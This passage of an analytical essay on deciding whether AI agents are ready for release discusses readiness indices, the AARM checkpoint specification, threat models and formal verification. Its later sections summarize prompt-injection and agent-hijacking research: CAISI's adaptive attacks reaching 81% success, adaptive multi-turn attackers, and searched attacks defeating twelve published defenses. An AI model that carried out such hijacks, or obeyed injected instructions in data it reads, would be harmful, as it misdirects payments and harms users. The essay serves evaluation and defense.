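| Evaluation (E) | Behavior under test, including task success, safety, tool use and resistance to manipulation | Does it pay the right suppliers and resist forged invoices? |
| Context (Q) | Quality of the instructions, reference material, tool descriptions and guardrails | Do its instructions say where bank details may come from? |
| Compliance (C) | Evidence that the agent meets the laws and controls that apply | May the company process this data, and can it prove it? |
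| Governance (G) | Ownership, approved scope, monitoring, incident response and rollback | Who can stop the agent, and who approved it? |

It combines the scores with a weighted geometric mean, where each w is a weight:

raw score = (E^w_E × Q^w_Q × C^w_C × G^w_G)^(1 / (w_E + w_Q + w_C + w_G))

With the default equal weights, this is the fourth root of the product. In the validation described below, any score under 1 counts as 1, so a zero on one dimension can't reduce the whole result to zero.

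Suppose the invoice agent scores 90 on Evaluation, 85 on Context and 80 on Compliance, but only 20 on Governance because nobody owns it and nobody has planned how to roll it back. Then

arithmetic mean = (90 + 85 + 80 + 20) / 4 = 68.75

geometric mean = (90 × 85 × 80 × 20)^(1/4) ≈ 59.1

Bousetouane's default thresholds are 65 for an agent that may pass review and 85 for one that is fully ready. The ordinary average would meet the threshold for review, but the geometric mean falls below it.

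The geometric mean penalizes a weak dimension, but strong dimensions can still partly make up for it. In the example, raising Governance from 20 to 30 would be enough for the agent to reach 65. An agent with perfect scores on three dimensions could reach 65 with a score of 18 on the fourth, and 85 with a score of 53. Bousetouane accepts this and relies on separate blocking rules for defects that nothing should offset.

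Those rules apply to prohibited uses, critical safety failures, breaches of tool-use rules, critical technical findings, missing mandatory compliance evidence and unresolved governance findings. They also apply if the agent's resistance to hallucination falls below a required floor, or if it isn't capable enough for the deployment's "risk tier". If any of them applies, a cap comes into force one point below the review threshold:

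final score = min(raw score, 64)

If the example agent also broke a tool-use rule, its score would stay at 59.1, which is already under the cap, but its result would change from "Not ready" to "Blocked". The cap matters more for an agent with a high raw score. If the example agent scored 80 on Governance instead of 20, its raw score would be 83.6, and the same breach would reduce it to 64.

A capped score also hides improvement. An agent that goes from 70 to 83 while the breach remains would show 64 both times, so the reports include the uncapped score and name the finding that caused the cap.

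There are four possible results:

- **Blocked:** a blocking condition applies, whatever the score.
- **Not ready:** the agent falls short of the minimum for its scope or risk tier.
- **Ready with caveats:** it passes review, but needs monitoring, restrictions or repairs.
- **Ready:** it reaches the full threshold and nothing blocks it.

If a dimension lacks enough evidence, the index marks the deployment as incomplete and caps it until the evidence arrives. *AgentAssay* instead sends inconclusive tests to a person. Bousetouane's rule is safer where the missing evidence might be unfavorable, because a company gains nothing by withholding it. But the rule can delay a sound agent because a document is missing.

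Blocking rules work with simpler formulas too. Ivey Business School's *AI Governance Framework* adds reversibility, stewardship and one minus criticality, for a total from 0 to 3. A project that scores 0.4 on reversibility, 0.4 on stewardship and 0 on criticality gets 1.8, which would normally be yellow. An override makes it red because reversibility and stewardship are both 0.4 or lower. AgentStripes' gates limit its ratings in a similar way. In all three schemes, the blocking rules catch low scores that an average can hide, so a company should probably spend more time on them than on choosing which mean to use.

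### Twelve configurations in healthcare and finance

Bousetouane tested the index on twelve configurations, which combined two fields (healthcare and finance), three models (Llama 3 8B, Llama 3.3 70B and Llama 4 Maverick) and two setups. The poor setup had weak instructions, loosely described tools and few guardrails, and the full setup improved all of these and added governance evidence.

Each configuration went through 25 turns of adversarial tests, called traps, which determined its index score. It then went through a 10-turn exam with different traps. It failed the exam if it had a release-blocking failure or more failures than its risk tier allowed.

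| Configurations | Index score | Result | Exam |
|---|---|---|---|
| All six with the poor setup | 19.81 to 56.78 | Blocked | All failed |
| 8B model, full setup, finance | 69.95 | Ready with caveats | Failed |
| 8B model, full setup, healthcare | 80.00 | Ready with caveats | Failed |
| 70B model, full setup, finance | 80.00 | Ready with caveats | Passed |
| 70B model in healthcare and Maverick in both fields, full setup | 90.63 to 92.17 | Ready | All passed |

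Bousetouane summarizes this with an AUC of 0.98. Here the AUC is the share of pairs, each with one failing and one passing configuration, in which the failing one has the lower score. Eight failures and four passes make 32 pairs. The index puts 31 in the right order and ties on one, which counts as half:

AUC = 31.5 / 32 ≈ 0.98

All six blocked configurations failed the ten-turn exam and all three ready ones passed, which is a good result on a very small sample. But two of the three rated "ready with caveats" also failed, so the result gives little help in the cases where a release committee would most need it. A company that released those three with some extra monitoring would have released two agents that couldn't pass the exam.

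Bousetouane also compares the index with simpler predictors, but the reported results don't match the published scores. Bousetouane reports an AUC of 0.80 for Evaluation alone and cites the gap between 0.80 and 0.98 as evidence that capability isn't readiness. But every failing configuration has an Evaluation score of 52.04 or less and every passing one has 96 or more, so Evaluation alone orders all 32 pairs correctly, for an AUC of 1.00. Bousetouane also credits the cap with raising the AUC from 0.97 to 0.98, but every blocked configuration was already below 64, so the cap changed no scores. On the published numbers, neither the cap nor the other three dimensions improved the prediction.

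Those dimensions can still be useful. The exam tests behavior, so it's unsurprising that an earlier test of behavior predicts it best. Ten turns of traps can't test whether a company knows who owns its invoice agent or could shut it down after a bad payment. Those abilities matter once something has gone wrong, and the exam ends before then. There is a reasonable case for including Governance in a release decision, but it rests more on argument than on this experiment.

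### Testing a tool with its own tests

A larger study ran the same twelve configurations through 10,000 turns in 1,000 sessions and found defects in 4,179 of them, or 41.79%.

| Model | Turns with a defect, poor setup | Turns with a defect, full setup |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3, 8B | 98.44% | 52.13% |
| Llama 3.3, 70B | 49.79% | 0.54% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 48.98% | 0.84% |

Replacing the poor setup with the full one cut the overall defect rate from 65.74% to 17.84%, and the 70B model with the full setup did far better than Maverick with the poor one. The smallest model still failed about half the time with the full setup, which supports the rule that blocks agents too weak for their job. A company could reasonably conclude that it should fix an agent's instructions and tools before paying for a better model.

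The full setup changed several things at once, so the study can't show which improvement helped. The traps are also designed to cause failures, so the 0.54% rate doesn't predict the rate for ordinary invoices. All three models are well behind the best available in late 2026. A stronger model might handle poor instructions better, or it might fail in new ways.

Bousetouane discloses working for the companies that develop the index and its testing software, ProofAgent Harness. This interest doesn't invalidate the results, but it makes the design of the validation more important. The exam used different traps from those that produced the scores, which rules out the simplest kind of circularity. But both sets came from ProofAgent's own software and were scored by the same method.

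The validation can therefore show that an agent that does badly on some of ProofAgent's traps tends to do badly on others, but not that the traps resemble what a fraudster would send or that agents rated "Ready" lose less money. If the scoring model never detects payments to accounts that aren't on the supplier record, it would miss the error in both the first set of tests and the exam, and the AUC could stay at 0.98.

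The choice of scoring model adds to this concern. *ProofAgent Harness* (Bousetouane, 2026) compared large and small models as judges of the same kinds of agents. Their scores out of 10 differed by 0.4 or less in seven of eight comparisons. In the other, the large judge gave a customer support agent 6.60 and the small one gave it 9.00. The small judge may have missed subtle failures, such as an agent revealing restricted billing information when the request was framed as fiction. The paper recommends large judges for certification and high-risk fields. Yet the index's validation, in healthcare and finance, used a small local model as its main judge to test whether cheap screening could work. Under the earlier paper's advice, a company should have a larger model rescore the record before releasing a payment agent on such a score.

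A further study would be more convincing if outsiders wrote the exam without seeing ProofAgent's traps, or if researchers tracked agents after release to see whether those with higher scores had fewer incidents.

### AARM's fixed minimum

A standard for a single release decision can list requirements without scoring them, so that any system that misses one fails. *Autonomous Action Runtime Management (AARM)* (Errico, February 2026) takes this approach in its specification for the checkpoint between an agent and its tools.

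| Requirement | What the checkpoint must or should do |
|---|---|
| R1 | Intercept every action before it happens, block what policy forbids, and never let actions through unchecked |
| R2 | Keep track of the user's request, earlier actions and the sensitivity of the data the agent has read |
| R3 | Judge each action against both fixed policy and the user's intent |
| R4 | Support five decisions: allow, deny, modify, ask a person, or defer until more is known |
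| R5 | Produce a signed, tamper-evident receipt for every action |
| R6 | Link each action to the person, service account, agent, session and privileges behind it |
| R7 | Measure how far the agent's actions have drifted from the original request |
| R8 | Export records to the company's security monitoring |
| R9 | Issue credentials with only the permissions each action needs |

The first six requirements are mandatory and make up AARM Core. All nine make up AARM Extended. A vendor that meets only some of the first six may say which ones, but may not call its product "AARM-compliant". The requirements aren't weighted, so excellent receipts can't compensate for a checkpoint that some actions bypass.

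The requirements are specific enough to test. For R1, a tester writes a rule that forbids an action, submits that action, and confirms that it had no effect and left a receipt. For R9, the tester requests a read operation and confirms that the credential can't write. Some details are stricter than they appear in the table. For example, the system must by default deny a deferred action that times out, and it must refuse new actions once too many are waiting.

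The test for R1 is much weaker than the requirement. R1 applies to every action, but the test checks only that one forbidden action is blocked, so passing it shows only that the checkpoint works on the route the tester chose. Claude Code's approval step, for example, worked for many commands but missed `ping`.

AARM also leaves most of the policy to the customer. Suppose a clerk tells the invoice agent to pay this week's invoices, and one is forged. Paying it matches the clerk's request, so a check of intent may well allow the payment. Only a rule that compares the account number with the supplier record would reliably stop it, and a company could run a fully compliant checkpoint without writing that rule. Compliance shows that the company has somewhere to enforce its rules, which is necessary but far from sufficient for a decision to release a payment agent.

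Even the minimum involves a debatable choice about threats. *Autonomous Action Runtime Management* (Errico, 2026), a shorter version of the specification, lists eleven classes of threat and requires conformant systems to address them all. One class is credentials with more access than the task needs, but R9, the most direct remedy, is only a recommendation. An invoice agent behind a Core system could therefore hold a credential that can rewrite the supplier record, with only a policy rule to stop the agent from doing so.

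To claim conformance, a vendor must run its product in production and submit evidence for each requirement. Errico (2026) explains in *Vanta donates AARM to the Cloud Security Alliance* that an AI agent now interviews vendors, which Errico at first did personally. The interview takes about an hour, and the agent asks for a document or screenshot to support every "yes". The working group makes the final decision. This process is much better than self-declaration, though a screenshot is weaker evidence than a test.

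In April 2026, three of the 42 companies in the registry were conformant: Noma Security, Runlayer and Formal. Airia (2026) announced in August that it had joined them. So AARM has a strict minimum, but it also has Core, Extended and the untested Aligned label, and Errico calls the first two "conformance tiers". The Cloud Security Alliance's *CSAI Foundation Announces Key Milestones to Secure the Agentic Control Plane* (2026) reports that the alliance took over AARM and simultaneously agreed to take over the Agentic Trust Framework, whose ranks run from Intern to Principal. The alliance evidently sees no conflict between a fixed minimum and a series of ranks.

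### Where the grades come back

The ProofAgent Index also relies on tiers. Its rules use the deployment's risk tier to determine whether an agent is capable enough, whether it meets the minimum for release, and how many failures its exam allows. Someone has to assign that tier before anyone can calculate the result. An agent that sorts mail and one that pays bills could behave identically in the tests and rightly get different release decisions.

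In Tuan and Sanyal's *Toward Pre-Deployment Assurance for Enterprise AI Agents* (2026), the single release decision depends on how much autonomy the agent will have. Under their Trust Certificate, an agent is approved if it passes at least 95% of its test scenarios, referred to a senior reviewer if it passes 80% to 95%, and rejected otherwise. The paper also defines four levels of autonomy, from suggesting actions to working alone, and requires more scenarios and a higher pass rate at each successive level.

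The verdict depends only on the overall pass rate, so an invoice agent that passed 970 of 1,000 scenarios but failed all 30 involving forged invoices would still be eligible for approval, with a pass rate of 97%. The certificate has also not been tested. Tuan and Sanyal's pilot compared ways of generating scenarios, and the best one covered 48.3% of a checklist of regulatory requirements, while a valid certificate is supposed to cover 95%.

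The Ivey framework has no named tiers for stakes, but its formula includes criticality in the score, so the requirements rise with the stakes. A project with a criticality of 1 can reach the green threshold of 2.0 only with perfect scores for reversibility and stewardship, while one with a criticality of 0.5 needs those two scores to total 1.5.

Choosing the weights is another judgment, and it can change the same agent's score. If a company gives Evaluation three times the weight of each other dimension, the example agent's raw score rises from 59.1 to 68.0, and the agent passes review. If the company gives the triple weight to Governance instead, the score falls to 41.2.

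The right weights depend partly on which risks worry the company. A company that takes invoices from a public mailbox has good reason to emphasize resistance to manipulation, which is only one of six things the Evaluation score covers. If it accepted invoices only through a secure portal, it might worry more about rollback after an ordinary mistake. A company can choose equal weights without naming any threat, but it is then assuming that the four dimensions matter equally, which few companies would find true of all their agents.

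A defender of the single decision can reasonably argue for replacing the general tiers with a separate baseline for each deployment. The invoice agent would then have its own requirements, weights and blocking conditions, and the company would release it if it met them. This may be the best approach for a company with three agents.

Writing and reviewing a new baseline for each agent becomes impractical when thousands of employees are building them, as at BNY. The company would group similar deployments and reuse their requirements, and once some groups' requirements included all of another's, it would have tiers again. Gradual release also brings back something like tiers. *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment* (2026) divides its readiness checklist into phases before, during and after deployment, and warns that even well-tested agents fail under conditions that developers didn't foresee.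 A cautious company might therefore let the invoice agent draft payments for a month, then send small ones, then larger ones. Each step needs its own release decision, and each approval should state what it covers, so that nobody mistakes permission to draft payments for permission to send them.

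## Can an agent be called safe without a threat model?

A vendor may still want to advertise its invoice agent as simply "safe", with no attackers or limits attached. The argument against letting it do so runs like this:

1. Any agent useful enough to deploy fails against some attacker or under some condition.
2. So an unqualified "safe" is either false, because it covers every attacker and condition, or silently leaves some of them out.
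3. Nobody can check or challenge limits that the vendor hasn't stated.
4. Therefore, anyone who says that an agent is safe should state the limits.

The first premise is true if even one attacker is powerful enough to defeat any agent. Someone who can bribe the clerks, rewrite the payment software and take over the bank will get the money, however good the agent is. An agent with no data, tools or permissions may be an exception, but it would have little practical use.

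A recent theorem shows why unlimited safety claims are hard to check. Pérez-Acle (2026), in *No finite rulebook can certify every safe program*, imagines a gatekeeper who must decide from a program's code whether it will ever do something forbidden, such as opening a safe. One program searches for an even number above 2 that isn't the sum of two primes, and opens the safe if it finds one. It is harmless only if Goldbach's conjecture is true, which was still unsettled in 2026. Watching the program run for a million steps can't show that it is harmless, because it might open the safe on the next step. Pérez-Acle proves that any finite rulebook based on machine-checkable evidence will either fail to clear some safe program or clear an unsafe one.

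The problem is solvable if the rule covers only a limited number of steps. If it covers the first million, the gatekeeper can run the program for a million steps and see whether it breaks the rule, though for some programs no reliable check is much faster. The theorem is about the worst case, and simulations with 2.2 million random programs suggest that typical programs rarely cause this difficulty. A gatekeeper can also accept only programs of a kind it knows how to check and reject the rest, including some harmless ones.

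### Claims that a test could refute

*On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) argues that researchers who defend machine learning models against adversarial examples, which are inputs designed to cause errors, should state the limits of their claims. Other researchers had quickly broken most published defenses, and the paper largely blames poor evaluation. It treats the threat model as part of the defense, because without one a claim is often "either not falsifiable or trivially falsifiable."

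Without a threat model, the claim that an invoice agent "resists fraud" doesn't specify which kinds of fraud it covers. If it covers every kind, a critic can refute it by bribing a clerk. But if the vendor can answer every successful attack by saying it meant some other kind of fraud, nobody can refute the claim.

*Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) gives an example of a complete claim that anyone with the model can try to disprove: 90% accuracy when the attacker has full access to the model and may change each pixel value by at most 0.031.

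Carlini and colleagues say a threat model should state the attacker's goals, knowledge and capabilities, and should assume the attacker knows how the defense works. They allow the defender to keep a small secret, such as an encryption key, but only if it is easy to replace and attackers can't extract it by probing the system. If an invoice agent pays anything under a secret threshold without review, that threshold would not qualify, because a fraudster could find it by sending invoices of different sizes.

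They also set the rule that an attack outside the stated threat model doesn't break a defense, because the defender never claimed to stop it. Such an attack may still show that the defense has little practical use.

### How safety standards use the word

Safety engineers have long treated "safe" as a relative term. ISO/IEC (1990) defined safety as "freedom from unacceptable risk of harm". ISO/IEC's *Safety aspects* (2014), the current guide for standards writers, defines it as "freedom from risk which is not tolerable" and treats "acceptable" and "tolerable" as synonyms. A risk is tolerable if people accept it "in a given context based on the current values of society". Electropedia's *safety* (2023), an entry on energy storage systems in an international technical vocabulary, adds that engineers should define intolerable risk case by case.

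The 2014 guide warns that the public often takes "safe" to mean protected from all hazards. It advises writers to avoid the word where they can and state the objective instead, as in "protective helmet" rather than "safety helmet". A vendor following this advice might say that its agent "pays only registered accounts" instead of calling it safe.

This definition only partly supports the argument. It makes safety depend on the context and on what society tolerates, but doesn't mention attackers. Two countries could face identical fraudsters and disagree about whether the same agent is safe, because one tolerates larger losses. A threat model therefore can't supply all the limits a safety claim needs.

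McDermid, Jia and Habli (2025), in *Upstream and Downstream AI Safety*, write that traditional safety engineering might assess a self-driving car for particular roads, speed limits and weather, while work on frontier AI typically looks beyond specific applications. Narayanan and Kapoor (2024), in *AI safety is not a model property*, object to the latter approach, arguing that we must specify a context "before we can even meaningfully ask an AI safety question." For example, a phishing email can be an ordinary message that links to a malicious web page. A model given only the message can't identify it as phishing, so it could reliably refuse to write phishing emails only by refusing to write any emails.

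The invoice agent has the same problem when it reads. A forged notice that a supplier has changed banks can contain exactly the same words as a genuine one, so the model can't determine from the text whether the supplier sent it. The company can find out by phoning the supplier.

Narayanan and Kapoor are mainly concerned with misuse, and think their argument applies less strongly to accidents and prompt injection. A reply, *AI safety is sometimes a model property*, argues that it sometimes makes sense to intervene in the model and sometimes in the system around it. This is a sensible point about where to put defenses, but it doesn't give "safe" a meaning without context, because a model that resists more injections is still better only at resisting certain attacks.

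### One agent, two threat models

A company might use an agent that pays only accounts on the supplier record. Suppliers can use a password to change their bank details through a web portal, but no email can change them. The company wants every payment to reach an account that the supplier owns.

| | First threat model | Second threat model |
|---|---|---|
| What the attacker controls | Any email sent to the company | The same, and one supplier's portal password |
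| Best available attack | Send forged bank details, which the agent can't use | Replace the supplier's account and wait for a genuine invoice |
| Does the money reach the supplier? | Yes | No |

The same agent, with the same code, model, permissions and invoices, is adequate for the first threat model and inadequate for the second. Similarly, a watch that keeps water out down to 50 meters is good enough for swimming but not for deep diving. Whether it leaks at 50 meters doesn't depend on the owner's opinion.

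Writing a threat model doesn't change what the invoice agent will do, so the agent's safety doesn't depend on having one. A commenter on *Systems that cannot be unsafe cannot be safe* makes the same objection about a car with a metal rod that meets a safety standard. The car would be equally safe with the same rod in a world without the standard. But the commenter also thinks it would be "quite dumb" to use the rod without a standard. The standard gives people a reason to rely on the rod, and a threat model can do the same for an agent.

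Calling a payment agent "safe" is ambiguous without a threat model because people have no shared idea of what such an agent should withstand. A buyer may assume that "safe" covers stolen passwords, while the vendor assumes that passwords are the buyer's problem. Another objection is that people understand the word without qualification. They do when it describes a bridge, and nobody assumes that a safe bridge would survive a bomb, because people have a rough idea of what bridges should withstand.

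### Accidents need no attacker

Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer, holds that accidents often arise from interactions between parts that all work as designed. A threat model alone would miss such accidents because there is no attacker to list. Suppose an agent sends a payment through a bank, which accepts it but confirms late. The agent retries as instructed, and the bank processes the second request as designed, so the payment goes out twice.

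Leveson's alternative, System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), starts from the losses the owner can't accept. Analysts identify the system states that could lead to those losses, then the actions or missing actions that could produce those states, and write constraints to prevent them. Unacceptable losses, like permissions, are easier for a company to list than attackers. One constraint may also address several causes. If the payment system rejects any invoice it has already paid, it blocks both a retry by the agent and a resubmission by a dishonest supplier.

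*Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues, 2026) applies STPA and two related methods to coding agents inside an imaginary AI laboratory, reconstructed from public documents. The paper questions whether monitoring that takes 30 minutes can keep up with agents that act much faster. It also finds that the published rules name someone who may expand a deployment but nobody who may shrink it. A list of attackers would probably reveal neither problem. However, the laboratories may have arrangements that they haven't published.

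Leveson's objection rules out any safety claim that covers only attackers. Naik and colleagues likewise want each deployment to have its own hazard analysis, even if the agent passes AgentStripes' safety gate. *Towards Verifiably Safe Tool Use for LLM Agents* (2026) proposes identifying an agent's hazards with STPA and controlling them with software that tracks information flows. It criticizes most research on such tracking in agents for considering only prompt injection.

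But hazard analysis doesn't justify an unqualified "safe", because its results also depend on the analysts' choices. Carlucci and colleagues say that different analysts would plausibly find different hazards. They defined losses from the developer's point of view, and acknowledge that this appears to understate the stakes for society. STPA also assumes worst-case conditions around the system, but no design will pass if those conditions include a person who controls every component. The analysts therefore have to decide what that person can't do, which means writing a threat model.

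Attackers can also trigger rare failures repeatedly. Carlini and colleagues consider a system that fails on one input in a billion. A million random tests would have less than a 0.1% chance of finding the failure. Honest suppliers might never trigger it, but a fraudster who found the right input could use it every day. A safety claim therefore needs to cover both accidents and attackers.

### What a proof leaves open

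Advocates of "guaranteed safe AI" would rather prove that a system is safe than keep testing it against attackers. Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024) argue in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* that testers can miss serious failures and that an attacker may be better at finding them. They compare AI with bridges, noting that about a quarter of those built in the 1870s collapsed within a decade and that better engineering theory later cut the failure rate to under 0.4% per decade.

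The approach has three parts. A world model describes mathematically how the AI system affects its surroundings, and a safety specification states which effects are acceptable. A verifier then proves that the system meets the specification or puts a bound on the chance that it doesn't. For the invoice agent, the proof could cover every possible email, so nobody would have to guess what a fraudster might write.

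The guarantee is only as good as the world model. Suppose the model is wrong with a probability of at most ε at each step. Then, over n steps,

probability that the specification holds ≥ (1 − ε)ⁿ

If ε is one in 10,000 and the agent makes 400 payments a day, with each payment counted as one step, the lower bound is 96% after one day and 37% after 25 working days. The real probability could be much higher, because an error in the model doesn't necessarily misdirect a payment, but the proof guarantees only the lower bound.

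Dalrymple and colleagues have a good answer to the complaint that world models will always be imperfect. Every safety strategy relies on assumptions about the world, and a world model makes them explicit. The argument for relative safety also requires explicit assumptions, so the two positions are closer than they first appear.

A proof can still remove some assumptions. *Containment Verification* (Moon and Varshney, 2026) verified PocketFlow, a small framework for building agents. It treated the language model as a black box that might request any action the framework allows it to express, and proved by machine that no request could make the framework violate its policy. The result doesn't depend on the model's training, its intelligence or what an attacker writes to it. A similar proof for the invoice agent could show that no email can lead to a payment outside the supplier record.

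Moon and Varshney also list what they trust, including the policy, the verification software, and the assumption that every outside effect goes through the interface they modeled. Their proof does not cover bugs in the operating system or hardware, such as a Linux kernel flaw they mention that went unnoticed for nearly a decade. It would also not cover a supplier record that already contained a thief's account.

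*AI Security Priorities* (2026) expects AI coding agents to make verification cheaper and more widely usable. This would help most with proving properties, but someone must still decide which properties to prove. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026), a survey, warns that a sound checker applied to the wrong formula gives "false assurance".

### Outcomes to rule out whatever the attacker does

Some outcomes seem serious enough to prevent no matter who the attacker is. *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability, From Model Risk to Systemic Risk* (2026) argues that detection and reversal aren't enough when a harm is irreversible and exceeds the risk an institution is willing to take. In those cases, it argues, either the agent must not have permission to act, or the action must go through a separate path that no agent controls and that requires its own authorization. *Agent Security is a Systems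 Problem* also calls for software to block prohibited actions, whether an attacker, a model error or a misaligned goal prompted them. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that some outputs, such as child sexual abuse material, are wrong in any context.

These are good reasons for unconditional rules. A rule that the agent must never change the supplier record needs no threat model, but a claim that the agent can't change it does, because the claim assumes that the permission system works and that no administrator grants the permission by mistake.

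Unconditional rules limit how a vendor can use a threat model. If a company decides that an agent must never be able to empty the company's account, the vendor can't satisfy that rule by assuming that every invoice is honest. The vendor has to show that the agent lacks the means to empty the account, or the company should withhold authority over it.

### Convenient threat models

The most troubling objection is that, even if safety is relative to a threat model, the builder usually chooses the threat model. Filae's *On the Threat Model* (2026), an essay on a personal website, describes a case from February 2026. The security company LayerX reported that a single Google Calendar event could let an attacker take over a computer running Claude Desktop Extensions, without a click from the user. The flaw had the maximum severity score of 10. According to Filae, Anthropic declined to fix it because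 it "falls outside our current threat model", and said the product was a local development tool for the user's own environment.

This explanation has some merit, since users install the extensions and decide what to connect to them. By Carlini and colleagues' rule, the attack may not have broken any promise Anthropic made. But strangers can send calendar invitations, and the user bears the resulting risk.

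Developers may also have reasons not to look for problems. Narayanan and Kapoor note that a developer who finds a misuse it can't prevent must admit to releasing the product despite knowing about it. They want outsiders with better incentives to lead the testing for misuse.

Once a threat model's limits are fixed, the claim that an agent is safe within them can be objectively true or false. The claim becomes arbitrary when the vendor picks the limits to make it true. To check for this, a reader can ask who set the limits, what justifies each exclusion, and who bears the loss if an excluded attack happens.

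A vendor can reasonably propose a threat model, because it knows the product best, but it shouldn't have the final word when others bear the losses. ISO/IEC tells standards writers to consider everyone a product affects and any reasonably foreseeable misuse, and Dalrymple and colleagues say society should ideally set its risk criteria through collective deliberation. For the invoice agent, the buyer could approve the limits on its own losses. But a supplier whose payment goes to a thief may wait weeks for the money, and the supplier wasn't a party to the sale of the agent. An industry standard or a regulator could represent suppliers, who can't negotiate with every customer's software vendor.

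Excluding a threat is justified if the attacker can't get the necessary access, if someone else has agreed to handle the risk and is able to, or if the people exposed to the risk would tolerate the remaining loss. Cost can count toward the last reason only if those people have a say in the trade-off.

| Exclusion | Vendor's reason | Is it justified? |
|---|---|---|
| Attackers who know how the agent checks invoices | The method is secret | No, because attackers can learn from which invoices it pays |
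| Stolen portal passwords | The buyer phones suppliers about every change | Yes, if the buyer has agreed and does it |
| Duplicate payments | No attacker is involved | No, because the company loses the money anyway |
| Forged invoices | The manual tells clerks to watch for them | No, if the vendor could have built in a check |

The last row follows ISO/IEC's order of priority. Designers should first remove or reduce a hazard through the design, then add guards, and only then rely on information for users, who may not follow it.

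### What outsiders need to contest a claim

A contestable claim for the invoice agent might read:

> Release 4.2, with the attached settings, pays only accounts on the supplier record and pays no invoice twice. This claim holds against anyone who can email the company, knows how the agent works and sends up to 10,000 messages in 30 days. It also holds if the bank's confirmation is late or missing. It relies on the supplier portal, the supplier record and the payment system's checks, and doesn't cover stolen portal passwords. The buyer has agreed to phone suppliers about every change of account and to cover a supplier's losses if it fails to call. The claim lapses on June 30, 2027, or earlier if the model, tools or settings change.

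An outsider could contest this claim in two ways. One is to find a counterexample, such as a payment to an unregistered account after 600 emails, which requires access to the same release and settings, or at least a faithful test copy. The other is to accept the claim as true but dispute its limits, for example by showing that thieves often steal portal passwords or that the buyer has stopped phoning. For that, the vendor must publish its exclusions and the reason for each.

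Outsiders who can't verify a control can still say what they would need to see. Carlucci and colleagues turn each unknown in the public record into a specific request for disclosure.

The expiry date matters because an agent keeps meeting new situations. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) argue in *Clawed and Dangerous* that no limited set of tests can rule out unsafe behavior when an agent meets new inputs and combinations of tools. They describe security as something to govern continuously rather than achieve once.

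Someone other than the vendor should also decide whether a reported attack falls within the claim, and earlier versions of the claim should stay public. Otherwise the vendor could respond to a successful attack by quietly adding it to the exclusions.

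## What attack tests can show about a tier

Suppose the vendor of release 4.2 hires testers to check its claim about 10,000 emails. They send 500 forged invoices, and the agent pays none of them. The attack success rate, the share of attempts in a test that achieve the attacker's stated goal, is 0%. The agent may be hard to fool, or the testers may have used forgeries it already recognizes. A tier could require a rate below some limit, but the rate depends on the attackers as well as the agent, and real attackers change their approach when it fails.

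### From 11% to 81%

In January 2025, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of NIST, showed how much the choice of attacks matters. Its *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations* describes tests of an agent running Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet in AgentDojo, a public test suite with simulated office, travel, messaging and banking tools. In each scenario, the agent had a legitimate task, and the data it read contained a malicious instruction.

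The strongest of the suite's own attacks succeeded 11% of the time. Red teamers (people who attack a system to test it) from CAISI and the UK AI Security Institute then used some of the office tasks to write new attacks for this model, and tried them on office tasks they had set aside. The strongest new attack succeeded against the same agent 81% of the time. The new attacks also worked in the other three environments, so an attacker may not need to know much about the company.

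CAISI also looked at five malicious goals, which ranged from sending a stranger a harmless email to stealing files, deleting the originals and demanding a ransom. On average, attacks achieved these goals 57% of the time. Running a malicious script was one of the easier goals and one of the most damaging, while stealing a large amount of data rarely worked. A company that saw only the average wouldn't know which goals to worry about. When CAISI tried each attack 25 times, the average rose to 80%.

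### How attempts add up

If every attempt succeeds with probability p, and the attempts are independent, then over k attempts

chance of at least one success = 1 − (1 − p)^k

| Success rate per attempt | 10 attempts | 100 attempts | 1,000 attempts | 10,000 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 9.6% | 63.4% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |
| 0.1% | 1.0% | 9.5% | 63.2% | over 99.9% |
| 0.01% | 0.1% | 1.0% | 9.5% | 63.2% |

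An agent that resists 99.99% of forged invoices would probably pay at least one out of 10,000. Fraudsters can send that many cheaply, and they may need only one large payment to succeed.

Real attempts aren't independent, though, and the formula can be wrong in either direction. It overstates the risk when an attacker keeps repeating the same attacks and some targets are much harder than others. With p at 57%, at least one of 25 independent attempts would almost certainly succeed, but CAISI's average reached only 80%. In an extreme case, if repeated attempts always achieved four goals out of five eventually but never the fifth, the average would never exceed 80%.

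The formula understates the risk when the attacker learns. Suppose a fraudster's first 100 invoices each have a 0.1% chance of success, and the failures then lead to an approach that works 20% of the time. The chance of at least one success in the first 110 attempts is

1 − (0.999^100 × 0.8^10) ≈ 90%

while a tester who had measured 0.1% at the start and assumed independence would predict about 10%. These numbers are invented, but Jain, Hartmann and Li, in *Adaptive Adversaries*, built a benchmark around this kind of learning. An AI attacker sees the agent's earlier replies and changes course between rounds, while the agent starts fresh each time. Counting only the attacker's first turn gives success rates of 0% to 1%, so a test that stopped there would miss everything the attacker learned afterward.

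A company can also reduce the number of attempts, for example by blocking a sender after a few suspicious invoices. This helps less with a public mailbox, because the fraudster can open another email account.

### Twelve published defenses

*The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) tested 12 published defenses with attacks designed for each one. Some of the defenses target prompt injection, and others target jailbreaks, in which the user tries to make a model break its developer's rules. Most had originally reported attack success rates near zero, but the new attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the 12.

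Two of the defenses change the prompt. Spotlighting marks which text to trust, and Prompt Sandwiching repeats the user's request after the untrusted material. AgentDojo's fixed attacks succeeded against them as little as 1% of the time, but an automated search for better attacks succeeded more than 95% of the time. Against MetaSecAlign, which trains the model on examples of attacks, the success rate rose from 2% with the fixed attacks to 96% with the search. Against filters that try to detect malicious text, the search succeeded more than 90% of the time for three of them and 71% of the time for PIGuard, the most resistant.

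The MELON defense runs the agent a second time with a different request and compares the actions, which works best if the attacker doesn't know about the second run. The attack search succeeded 76% of the time without that knowledge and 95% with it. Secrecy helped a little, but even with it, attacks succeeded too often for the agent to be ready to pay bills.

The attackers had plenty of computing power, which an invoice fraudster may lack. Against filters, their search also used the filter's confidence that each text was malicious, whereas someone who emails invoices usually learns only whether the money arrives. Tests for a tier that covers only attackers with email could reasonably give them less feedback, provided the tier's description includes this limit. Nasr and colleagues also warn against comparing the rates across defenses, because the tests differed. They still think filters are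 useful against unsophisticated attacks.

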